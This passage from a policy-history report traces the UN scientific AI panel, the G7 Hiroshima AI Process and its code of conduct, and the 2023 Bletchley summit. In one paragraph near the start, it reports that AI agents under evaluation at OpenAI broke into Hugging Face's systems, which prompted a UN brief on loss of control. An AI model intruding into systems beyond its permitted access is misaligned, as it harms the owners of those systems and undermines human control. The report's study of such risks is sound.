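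Governments then spent almost a year agreeing on the details. Global Partners Digital (2025) welcomed an early draft that had an independent committee help choose the panel's members, but considered a later draft "a clear regression". The General Assembly established both the panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025. IISD, a research institute that tracks UN negotiations, confirms in *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025) that the advisory body had recommended both.

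The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and first met on 3 March 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, and the journalist Maria Ressa. In June Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warned that the panel would need to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy (*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Council on Foreign Relations).

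Catastrophic risk has been more prominent in the panel's work than it was at the advisory body's launch. When the panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The report also covers jobs, human rights, culture and the environment.

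In September the panel published a brief on the loss of human control over AI, prompted by an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that stopping the agents did not guarantee that humans could reliably control such systems. It did not predict a severe loss of control. The brief was a direct response to the 2026 incident rather than to the warnings of 2023, but the 2023 surge of concern helped ensure that the UN had a panel ready to write it.

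The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings, has moved more slowly. The President of the General Assembly launched it at an informal meeting on 25 September 2025. According to IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue's first full session was set for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs.

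## Adapted: the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 had worked on AI for seven years before its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, but its officials had not planned a process on generative AI. They took up the subject that spring while preparing for a ministers' meeting about something else. The surge gave them a new topic, and by the autumn it had also influenced what they wrote about generative AI.

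### From Takamatsu to Hiroshima

Japan used its 2016 G7 presidency to raise the subject of AI. At a meeting of ministers in Takamatsu that April, it proposed draft guidelines for AI research and development. Sakamura (2023), in *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit*, credits this proposal with starting the international discussions that led to the OECD AI Principles.

Other presidencies continued the work on AI. *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024) lists a vision of "human-centric AI" under Italy in 2017, a common vision for the future of AI under Canada in 2018 and the launch of the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. The work had probably slowed somewhat by 2022, though. When G7 ministers summarised their record on AI in April 2023, they mentioned no achievement later than the Global Partnership.

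Yoichi Iida, who compiled that chronology, is an official at Japan's communications ministry, which wrote the 2016 proposal. According to Informa's *Yoichi Iida*, a conference biography, he chaired the G7's working group on information technology in 2016. In 2019 he chaired the G20 task force that prepared the G20's AI principles, and that November he became chair of the OECD's digital policy committee, which later revised the OECD AI Principles. In 2023 he chaired both the G7's regular digital working group and its new group for the Hiroshima process. Most of the other participants probably already knew him and the subject.

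### An agenda about something else

Iida explained how the process began at a public discussion on 8 October 2023, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI* (2023). At the start of Japan's presidency, he aimed to bridge the gaps between G7 members' approaches to AI. The EU was negotiating its binding AI Act, while Japan, the United States and others preferred voluntary guidance.

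Iida first encouraged the Europeans to endorse an open environment for innovation based on soft law, but he found it "a little bit difficult" to reach common ground. The group therefore settled on interoperability, which meant that each member would keep its own kind of rules, but the rules should be transparent and predictable enough for companies to work under several sets.

Generative AI interrupted these talks. Iida recalled that it "came up all of a sudden", probably in mid-March or even April. Ministers were due to meet on 29 April, which left too little time to work out a position, so they agreed to continue after the meeting.

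The documents the ministers published on 30 April fit this account. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) covers cross-border data, digital infrastructure, internet governance, emerging technologies and competition as well as AI. Most of its AI section is about standards, shared tools and interoperability, and only one paragraph is about generative AI. The G7 (2023) also adopted an action plan for AI interoperability that day. Generative AI appears in it once, as an example of something members should prepare for.

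Iida's account is more credible because parts of it are unflattering. He admitted that his first aim had failed and that his group had been unprepared for a technology already used by millions. An official who wanted credit for foresight would more likely have claimed that generative AI was on the agenda from the start.

By Iida's dates, ChatGPT's release in November did not immediately change the G7's plans. In the second half of March, officials would have been reading about GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and Italy's order against OpenAI. Iida attributed the change to "the rapid rise of generative AI in the market" and its spread through society, which describes the product shock, and did not single out any of these events.

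### What the leaders added

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima three weeks after the ministers and took over most of their plan.

| | Ministers, 30 April 2023 | Leaders, 20 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When to take stock of generative AI | "In the near term" | "Immediately" |
| Next step | Future G7 discussions | A working group and a named process |
| Deadline | None | End of 2023 |
| Suggested topics | Governance, copyright and other intellectual property, transparency, disinformation, responsible use | The same five |
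| Outside help | OECD and Global Partnership on AI | The same two |

The leaders' decision was still important. A plan for future discussions can easily lapse when the presidency passes to another country, but the leaders set a new deadline at the end of Japan's term. They also instructed ministers to set up the working group.

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced on 15 May that he wanted a "Hiroshima AI Process", according to Sim (2023), in *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*. Sim also reports that Kishida met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. On 9 May an AI specialist played him a fake version of his voice, made after two hours of training. Two days later, at the first meeting of Japan's new AI Strategy Council, Kishida named deepfakes and privacy leaks as risks.

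The statement on extinction risk cannot have prompted the process, because it came ten days after the leaders' decision and a month after the ministers chose the topics. The pause letter came before both, so it could have prompted the process. Its signatories warned of propaganda and asked for watermarks, which overlaps with the G7's interest in disinformation and transparency.

The rest of the G7's list matches the letter poorly. The ministers and leaders did not propose a pause, limits on training more powerful models, or research into keeping control of them. They also included copyright, which the signatories had not asked governments to address and which has little to do with catastrophe. Copyright is a natural concern for governments whose writers and artists have just seen what an image generator or chatbot can produce.

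Others who examined the process closely have also described it as a response to products. A slide headed "How it started" in Teramura and Iida's *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (2025) lists four events: the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the two G7 meetings. It omits the pause letter, but this is only weak evidence because the slide dates from two years later and leaves out much else. Soon after the summit, Hiroki Habuka analysed the G7's April and May texts in CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI* and found more concern about harmful content than about risks inherent in AI, such as unpredictable behaviour.

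The letter may have made generative AI seem more urgent to some of the governments involved, but it would not explain the topics by itself. The sudden arrival of generative AI products is enough to explain both the topics and the timing.

### A host that did not share the alarm

The Japanese government was an unlikely leader for a campaign against catastrophic AI. In *Norms in New Technological Domains*, Ichikawa (2025) measured the share of sentences about AI governance in government AI documents from before the surge. It was 2.5 per cent in Japan's April 2022 strategy, compared with 24 per cent in the United Kingdom's 2021 strategy, 26 per cent on the US government's AI website in December 2022 and 65 per cent in the EU's 2020 white paper.

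The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The EU wrote its white paper largely to prepare for regulation, so we would expect a high figure, whereas Japan's strategy was mainly about getting organisations to use AI. Japan also published its governance guidelines separately, and its economy ministry had updated them three months before the strategy. Ichikawa accepts that Japanese officials had followed the debate on AI ethics for years, and attributes the low figure to a lack of public interest.

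Ichikawa distinguishes two kinds of AI risk. The first is the ordinary social harm that any new technology can cause, such as accidents or violations of rights. The second is that AI will develop into artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and threaten humanity's survival. Ichikawa's larger argument is that Japan shares the concern about the first but not the West's anxiety about the second, and so sees little need for strict rules in advance.

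The explanation is partly religious. In Ichikawa's view, Christianity reserves the creation of intelligent beings for God, so building one seems blasphemous and dangerous, whereas Shinto and Buddhism draw no sharp line between people and objects. Japanese popular culture also tends to show robots as friends. These generalisations are sweeping and hard to test. Ichikawa also gives more practical reasons for Japan's preference for soft law, including that precautionary rules are hard to enact in its legal system and that businesses usually follow government guidelines anyway.

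The government's behaviour in spring 2023 is better evidence that fear of AI was not its main motive. Sim counted at least six cabinet ministers who had publicly promoted using ChatGPT to raise productivity. One government source compared Japan to a tortoise overtaking hares held back by regulation.

ChatGPT did change Japanese policy. Ichikawa writes that its release raised interest in the risks of AI, and that the new AI Strategy Council's first summary of the issues, in May 2023, focused on the risks of generative AI. The council still recommended voluntary efforts by businesses.

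Japan had another reason to want an agreement. It cannot set standards through the size of its AI industry, as the United States can, or through its regulations, as the EU can. Ichikawa argues that Japan has therefore tried to be useful to both by making their systems compatible, and that its AI strategies have emphasized this more than reducing risks at home. The host's wish for influence helped cause the G7's work on AI in 2023, but it had already produced the interoperability agenda before generative AI came up, so it does not explain why the G7 turned to generative AI.

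### Asking governments what worried them

The leaders had asked for an early review of the opportunities and risks of generative AI, and the OECD did most of it. The OECD began on 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, with an online round table for its new expert group on AI futures. According to the OECD (2023), one of the group's three co-chairs was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the pause letter. People who worried about advanced AI therefore had access to the process almost from the start.

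The OECD then sent a questionnaire to G7 members and wrote up the results in July and August. Ministers received the report on 7 September. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) describes the results as a "snapshot in time" that reflects trends from the first half of the year.

Governments ranked disinformation as the greatest risk, followed by copyright infringement, threats to privacy, and bias and discrimination, according to testimony that Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, gave to a parliamentary committee that autumn (openparliament.ca). In their September statement, the G7 ministers also named transparency, security and safety as areas of concern (G7, 2023).

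With so few governments responding, one or two different answers could have changed the ranking. It was also not independent of earlier decisions, because the OECD based its review on the priorities in the leaders' communiqué, which already included disinformation and copyright. Even so, governments filled in the questionnaire during or after the period when AI scientists and company executives were warning of extinction, and their top four concerns were all harms that existing systems could cause.

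### From company promises to a G7 code

On 21 July 2023, while the OECD was compiling its report, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to President Biden. The promises, set out in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), applied only to generative models more powerful than any yet released.

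American officials intended the promises to have influence abroad. In a fact sheet published the same day, the White House reported that it had already consulted 20 governments about them, including the other six G7 countries. It wanted the promises to "support and complement" the Hiroshima process. The administration also planned to work with allies on an international code of conduct.

In May, the leaders had asked only for discussions. By 7 September, G7 ministers were calling a code of conduct for AI developers one of the most urgent priorities for the world and had published ten draft principles as its basis. All eight of the American promises have a counterpart among the ten, some in almost the same words. For example, both lists include a duty to publish a system's capabilities, limitations and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The two principles without a close counterpart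 concern risk-management policies and technical standards, and standards had been central to the G7's work in April.

The full code followed on 30 October. Under its first action, developers should test their systems for a list of risks taken mostly from the American document.

| Risk to test for | Companies' promises, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Adds nuclear, and mentions non-state actors |
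| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Nearly identical |
| Control of physical systems | Included | Adds interference with critical infrastructure |
| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves | Adds models that train other models |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Adds breaches of privacy and other laws |
| Disinformation and threats to democracy | Not on the list | Included |
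| Chain reactions that harm a whole city or community | Not on the list | Included |

The similarities are too close to be a coincidence. After mentioning the risk of cyberattacks, both documents add that "such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications". The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* also contains the phrase "organizations making these commitments", which makes sense in a list of promises that companies have made but is odd in a code that governments are asking them to adopt. The code's passage on weapons also seems to have lost a comma in copying.

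G7 officials also changed the document. They added an eleventh action on personal data and intellectual property, which ministers were still considering in September, went into more detail on human rights, and asked developers to apply the code at every stage of a system's life. But much of the code consists of things that developers "should" do or are "encouraged" to do, whereas the companies had written that they "commit" to most of their promises.

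### Where the May topics went

All five of the leaders' topics remained in some form, but they were no longer the main focus. Governance became the fifth action, on risk-management policies, and transparency became the third, on public reporting. Disinformation appears in the list of risks, after weapons and self-replication, and is one reason for the seventh action, on watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content.

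Governments had ranked copyright second among their worries, but it comes in the last action, where developers are only "encouraged" to put safeguards in place. The G7 left responsible use until December because Iida's working group had decided to deal with developers before users.

However, the leaders' list in May did not include weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication or the theft of model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The G7's focus had also shifted from generative AI in general to "the most advanced AI systems", though the code does not use the term "frontier AI".

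Self-replication is the most revealing addition. Whether a model can copy itself matters to people who fear losing control of AI, but not to a government worried only about fake videos or copyright. It was a natural question for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders had signed the extinction statement seven weeks before the White House meeting.

The G7 therefore almost certainly took its list of severe risks from the American document, and the catastrophic-risk warnings likely contributed to that document. The second claim is weaker because the companies' own researchers could have proposed the tests without any public campaign. Governments have also worried about weapons proliferation for decades. Officials usually treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as one category, which may be the only reason the G7 added nuclear weapons to the list.

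The shock of new AI products led the G7 to start the process in spring 2023. Warnings about AI risk influenced the text only later, in the summer and autumn, mostly through American companies and the White House. If the companies had made no promises in July, the G7 might still have produced a code by the end of the year, but it would probably have followed the governments' own ranking of risks much more closely, and officials would have had to write more of it themselves.

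The borrowed wording may also help explain how the G7 agreed on a detailed code so quickly. The United States could hardly object to text it had negotiated. The leading American companies had already accepted most of the content, so the code was probably easier for them to follow than one based on the concerns of authors, artists or privacy regulators.

Governments published the code two months before their deadline and two days before the Bletchley summit. The G7 leaders mentioned the summit in their accompanying statement (G7, 2023), and some of them may have wanted to finish first. But ministers had decided in September to send the code to leaders ahead of the rest of their work, so competition with the British was not the only reason for the date.

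### The December framework

G7 ministers completed the process on 1 December 2023 with a "comprehensive policy framework". Teramura and Iida list its four parts: the OECD's report, guiding principles for everyone involved with AI, the code for developers, and joint projects on problems such as disinformation.

The wider set of principles repeats the eleven for developers and extends them to others, including users, where appropriate. Ministers added a twelfth principle on responsible use, encouraging people to learn more about AI and share information about its risks. In summarizing this principle, Teramura and Iida give only one example of a risk, the spread of disinformation.

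Japanese leaders have continued to talk about AI in these terms. In May 2024 Kishida spoke of the need to "confront the dark side of AI, such as the risk of disinformation" (quoted in GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the dark side of AI*). In *Video Message by Prime Minister ISHIBA* (2025), Ishiba named information manipulation and leaks of sensitive data as risks. None of these risks comes from the more alarming half of the code's list, which is consistent with the more alarming items having come from outside Japan.

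### A wider circle of supporters

The G7 is small, and its members knew that other countries might not welcome rules they had no part in writing. Kishida responded in May 2024 by announcing the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose members support the spirit of the principles and code. The group had 53 members by the end of June 2024 and 56 in May 2025, after Cambodia, Malaysia and Vietnam joined.

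The group is less global than these figures make it sound. Of the 53 members in Iida's 2024 list, 28 were the EU and its member states. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Mexico had joined, but China had not. Members also commit to very little. They mainly meet to exchange information. Officials from about 40 countries attended the first in-person meeting, in Tokyo in February 2025.

At that meeting the group also launched a Partners' Community for companies and international organisations. It began with 23 participants, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the World Bank.

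David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media in 2024 that Japan would "nudge countries, not judge countries". He doubted that the process could produce much beyond high-level principles of limited value. His doubt was reasonable, but the G7 was already working on something more practical.

### What the companies report

G7 governments had promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring whether developers followed it. Italy made this a priority of its 2024 presidency. The OECD designed a reporting system at the G7's request and tested it that year, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The G7 agreed on the final questionnaire in December, and the system opened on 7 February 2025.

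Any organisation can take part by answering the questionnaire, which has seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and protecting systems
- reporting to the public
- internal governance and handling of incidents
- labelling AI-generated content
- research on safety and social risks
- benefits to people and the wider world

Some questions need only a yes or no, while others require explanations. One question in the first section is how each organisation defines and classifies risks, so participants have some freedom to decide which dangers to discuss. The OECD publishes all the answers, and participants can be identified by a logo.

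The first reports appeared on 22 April 2025. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and several large Japanese companies among the participants. By July 2025 there were 20 participants, seven of them Japanese. Another was a preparatory school in South Korea, which is unlikely to be a developer of the most advanced AI systems.

The OECD analysed the reports in September 2025 and found that larger developers tended to have more advanced methods for assessing risks to society as a whole, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Smaller organisations concentrated on specific risks and often gave information directly to clients in their contracts. Many participants were improving their testing methods, which included deliberate attacks on their own systems and AI tools for finding problems,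 according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*.

The OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* describes the reports as a sign of "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency". This claim needs some caution because the OECD runs the reporting system and has an interest in its success. Participation is voluntary, and companies with good practices to describe are more likely to volunteer. The reports also consist of the companies' own answers. Still, outsiders can use them to compare developers and to check a company's later conduct against what it wrote, which was much harder before the code had a reporting system.

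Incomplete participation is the system's most obvious weakness. Of the seven companies whose promises shaped the code, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had reported by July 2025, but Amazon, Inflection and Meta had not. No Chinese developer had reported either.

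## Created: the Bletchley summit and declaration

Governments had not called for the Bletchley summit at any earlier meeting. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced it on 7 June 2023, before it had a date or a venue. Of the five cases, the surge of concern could have had the most influence on this one. But British officials had written about catastrophic AI risk well before ChatGPT's release, and Sunak had other reasons to want a summit.

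### British policy before the surge

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning one that would pursue aims its makers did not intend. It also promised that the government would work with defence officials, security officials and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

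This was the last of ten actions in the governance chapter, and ministers set no date or meeting for it. Abroad, they planned to influence work others had already started at the OECD, the Council of Europe and UNESCO.

Ten months later the UK government sounded less worried. *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) said regulators should focus on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical or low risks". That advice was about ordinary businesses, so it does not prove that anyone had changed their mind about catastrophe, but it gave little sign that the government would soon call world leaders together.

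The idea of an AI summit also had precedents. In 2018, a House of Lords committee recommended that the government hold a global summit in London to agree on a common framework for ethical AI. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea hosted a summit on military AI, which the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mentions. The military summit took place less than three months after ChatGPT's release, so its hosts had almost certainly begun planning it before the release.

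Neither of these was a plan for Bletchley. The Lords committee was interested in AI ethics generally, and the Dutch and Koreans in weapons. The safety of the most capable general-purpose models was a new subject for a summit, and the British had to draw up a new guest list for it. "Created" is still the best label, though "revived" would be reasonable if the summit the Lords proposed counts as the same proposal.

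### From white paper to summit

The best record of British thinking just before the decision is a white paper on AI regulation from March 2023. The 2021 strategy had promised it for early 2022, so it was not a reaction to ChatGPT, although the delay gave officials time to add passages about large language models. In it, the government judged it "premature" to regulate these models specifically, because doing so might stifle innovation.

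Officials proposed a central team to monitor risks across the economy, including unlikely but severe ones such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) said that researchers in Cambridge were encouraged by this passage and looked forward to advising on it. But 2023's surge of concern may not explain the passage, since officials had considered the need for a central team in response to a consultation that closed in September 2022.

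The chapter on international work lists the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the G7, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and several standards bodies, but does not mention a British summit.

On 24 April the UK government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. In the announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers talked mostly about productivity, public services and "sovereign" capability, meaning Britain should not depend entirely on foreign companies. They also wanted the models to be safe, largely so that businesses and the public would trust and use them. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired a government agency for ambitious research, would advise Sunak while the taskforce looked for a chair.

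The subject had widened a month later, on 24 May, when Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the UK government's account, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak told them that Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion of safety measures. The account does not mention a summit.

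Two weeks after that meeting, Sunak announced the summit during a visit to Washington. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that he sought President Biden's backing to host it. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the previous week's extinction statement, along with recent talks at the G7 and OECD, the size of Britain's AI industry and the country's freedom to act quickly outside the European Union.

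The clearest sign of a shift is the change in the stated purpose of the £100 million. In April ministers planned to spend it on computing infrastructure and buying AI for public services. On 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) presented the same sum as more than any other government was spending on AI safety. Six days later ministers appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. One of its main jobs was now safety research before the summit, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

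Some of this was just presentation, but the taskforce's work did change. In October, Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute to continue that work.

### What changed between March and June?

When the white paper came out, ChatGPT had been available for four months and GPT-4 had just been released. The British government had therefore seen the new products and still planned to work through existing forums. The pause letter, the G7's Hiroshima summit, the Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement all attracted attention over the next ten weeks or so.

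Dragos Tudorache, who was helping to steer the EU AI Act through the European Parliament, thought the letter made the difference. He said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after it appeared, and that until then everyone in British politics had been "asleep at the wheel". Tudorache had a rival law to promote and was unfair about the 2021 strategy. His timeline does fit the documents, although white papers take months to write, so officials may already have been more worried in March than they said publicly.

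The extinction statement is less likely to have been decisive. It came only days before the announcement, and six days after Sunak had discussed existential threats with three company heads who went on to sign it. Promising a summit that autumn without naming a place takes little preparation, so the statement could have made the difference. But Sunak would have heard the same warning from the same people without it.

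### Three explanations

Accounts of why Sunak held the summit fall into three groups, which predict different evidence.

| Explanation | Who gives it | Evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of catastrophe, and the people who advised on them, persuaded Sunak to act | Sunak; in part, his critics in Brussels | An agenda about future models and loss of control; new specialists in government; invitations to rivals as well as allies |
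| ChatGPT and similar products forced governments to respond | Reporters who covered the policy debate | An agenda about disinformation, privacy, copyright and jobs |
| Sunak wanted a role for Britain and a legacy for himself | British and American commentators | An announcement before the agenda was ready; promotion of British industry; personal publicity; few costly commitments |

Sunak (2023) gave his own reasons in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, six days before the summit. He quoted the extinction statement in full and argued that leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act" when AI's biggest developers warned of such risks. He also said that losing control of AI was among the most unlikely outcomes, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet.

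A leader seeking prestige would probably have said the same, so what his government did is more useful evidence.

The UK government did most of what we would expect if the warnings had caused the summit. In August it promised talks on "safety at the frontier of AI technology" in *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*. In October it published a paper on frontier AI that drew on intelligence assessments, according to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. It also hired AI researchers, redirected the taskforce and founded a permanent institute, as a truly worried government probably would.

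There is less evidence about the advisers. Clifford knew the heads of the leading AI companies personally and helped to design the taskforce in spring 2023, according to TIME. Think tanks that study extreme risks could also reach officials formally through the white paper's consultation, which stayed open until 21 June. One of them, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, wrote in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* of "heightened concern around societal-scale risks" since March. But what Clifford told Sunak in private is not public, and advisers' influence is easy to overstate when their advice happens to match the government's actions.

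The shock of new chatbots explains the taskforce announced in April better than the summit announced in June. Ministers introduced the taskforce by referring to ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and they were more interested in using such systems than restraining them. If ordinary worries about chatbots had also produced the summit, its agenda should have looked like the G7's list from May, with copyright and disinformation near the top. But the Bletchley Declaration does not mention copyright, and it presents disinformation as a risk that frontier systems might amplify.

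The products still mattered indirectly. The pause letter was a reaction to GPT-4, and scientists' warnings about AI would have attracted far less attention if millions of people had not just tried a chatbot.

Plenty of evidence points to ambition as a motive for the summit. Sunak announced it 11 weeks before his government named the venue and nearly 13 weeks before it published the objectives. The announcement also covered Palantir's choice of London for its European headquarters, new OpenAI and Anthropic offices, and scholarships. On 12 June Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". After the summit he interviewed Elon Musk on stage, an event that had no regulatory role.

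In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, described Sunak as a prime minister "with one eye on his legacy". The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* quotes the Times journalist Chris Smyth as saying that Sunak had three aims for the summit and that only one had much to do with AI. Sunak was unpopular and faced an election by January 2025, which gave him a political motive for holding the summit.

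Sunak also held off on regulation despite the warnings. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", he said in October, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Tudorache thought it made no sense to describe a substantial risk and then do nothing about it. Sunak's argument is a reasonable case for delaying detailed rules, but it also suited a government that wanted AI companies to invest in Britain.

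Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, told reporters that Sunak had focused on existential risk to avoid duplicating the work of other forums such as the G7. His account partly connects the explanations above, because it suggests that Britain wanted a role and chose the subject that nobody else had taken.

That subject was also unclaimed in 2021 and 2022. British officials had already included catastrophic risk in a strategy by then, but no prime minister had used it. It is hard to imagine Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, or Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, travelling to Bletchley in 2022 to discuss losing control of AI. The warnings made an obscure concern prominent enough for a leader to hold a summit on it.

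The summit therefore probably required both Sunak's ambition, which mostly explains why Britain hosted it, and the warnings, which mostly explain its subject. Without the warnings, Sunak might still have looked for a British role in AI, but most likely through the G7 or a summit on investment and regulation. Britain could also have responded to the warnings at home and left diplomacy to others if he had lacked that ambition.

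### Two days at Bletchley

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. On 1 November they held round tables on the risks of frontier AI and on what governments, companies and scientists should do about them. A smaller group of leaders and company heads met the next day.

The summit's discussions were less apocalyptic than its publicity. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary by Michael Frank for CSIS, a Washington think tank, divides them into four subjects: misuse, unexpected new abilities, loss of control, and harm from the spread of AI through society, including bias, unemployment and concentrated economic power. Delegates considered current systems "relatively easily controlled" and did not think they posed an existential risk.

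Some participants wanted to go much further than the declaration. According to the chair's summary, they discussed whether:

- developers should have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it
- governments should test models while companies are still training them
- AI in critical infrastructure should have an off-switch that cannot fail
- voluntary promises should eventually become law

They left these ideas for later summits and agreed on a narrower plan, under which a group of governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. Seven companies had already published their safety policies at the British government's request, and the same seven had made promises to the White House in July.

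Governments also supported a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio. Sunak said the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the idea. The panel had also inspired the Canadian and French plan of 2018, so this part of Bletchley was closer to reviving an earlier idea than creating a new one.

### Critics and defenders

Many of the critics thought the summit was about the wrong risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told ITPro Today that AI was "already causing problems in the present". Harris made the same point in a speech at the American embassy on the first day. If an elderly patient loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

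Others objected to the guest list. Most of the civil society organisations that came to London for the summit were not invited to Bletchley, so they met separately at the British Library. CSIS reports that some of them saw the narrow agenda as a sign that powerful companies had captured the subject of AI safety. An anonymous source told ITPro Today that Harris's office helped get a few more civil society leaders invited.

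These criticisms bear on the summit's causes as well as its merits. Companies that expect regulation might prefer governments to worry about future models instead of present products. But the companies disagreed. Meta sent senior people to Bletchley to argue for a much more relaxed view of the dangers, and several delegates were suspicious of its practice of releasing model weights for anyone to use.

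Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and defended the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He found a polite but fundamental disagreement among people who feared extinction, AI optimists, and those like himself who saw separate, manageable security problems.

Martin shared some of the critics' concern about the summit's emphasis. He recalled that governments preparing for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" had paid too little attention to the flawed software that criminals and spies exploited every day. He supported the summit anyway, because the designers of the early internet had never held such a conversation about misuse, and because he thought "the alternative was not a better summit" but nothing at all.

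That counterfactual claim is too strong for AI diplomacy in general, because the G7 was finishing its code of conduct and the UN had just launched its advisory body. It is much more plausible for a meeting of governments and companies on frontier AI, since no other government is known to have been planning one.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended the choice of subject. He told ITPro Today that governments should not wait until "the eve of AGI" to discuss its risks, and that bias and disinformation deserved equal attention.

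Reviews of the results were fairly positive. *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) reported limited but meaningful progress. Matthew Gill thought the agreements were near the upper end of what anyone could have expected two weeks earlier, but suggested that British influence might already have peaked.

### What governments signed

Governments published the declaration on the summit's first day. Most of its subjects were already in the OECD or G20 principles of 2019. The table, based on the full text in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), shows which passages governments could plausibly have agreed on in 2019.

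| Subject | What governments wrote in 2023 | Plausible in 2019? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and can help with health, education and climate | Yes |
| Rights and fairness | Human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy all need attention | Yes |
| Development | Richer countries should help developing countries build AI capacity and close the digital divide | Yes |
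| Deceptive content | AI that manipulates or generates content may bring unforeseen risks | Possibly, with less emphasis |
| Catastrophic harm | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident | No |
| Loss of control | Risks may come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | No |
| Developers' duties | Companies that build frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility to test and evaluate it | Only in general terms |
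| Future cooperation | Governments will use existing forums and hold more AI safety summits | Only the part about existing forums |

Nearly all the new material is about frontier AI, which here includes some specialised systems with dangerous abilities. Governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Specialists could have written those passages in 2019, because researchers were already working on how to align AI with human intent, but governments had less reason to. The language models of 2019 were too weak to help a hacker or a terrorist much, and in that year's OECD principles, governments asked for little more than ordinary product safety. Judging by its strategy, Britain might have been willing to sign something similar in 2021, but it is difficult to see 27 other countries joining it.

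The more familiar passages on rights, fairness and development may have been necessary to get signatures. Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria had little to gain from a text only about the dangers of models built in California and London.

The declaration is also milder than Sunak's speech. It uses the word "catastrophic" once and does not mention extinction, existential risk or superintelligence. It sets no limits on any model and recommends "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. The phrase "existing international fora" appears four times, which may mean that some governments were wary of a new British-led process.

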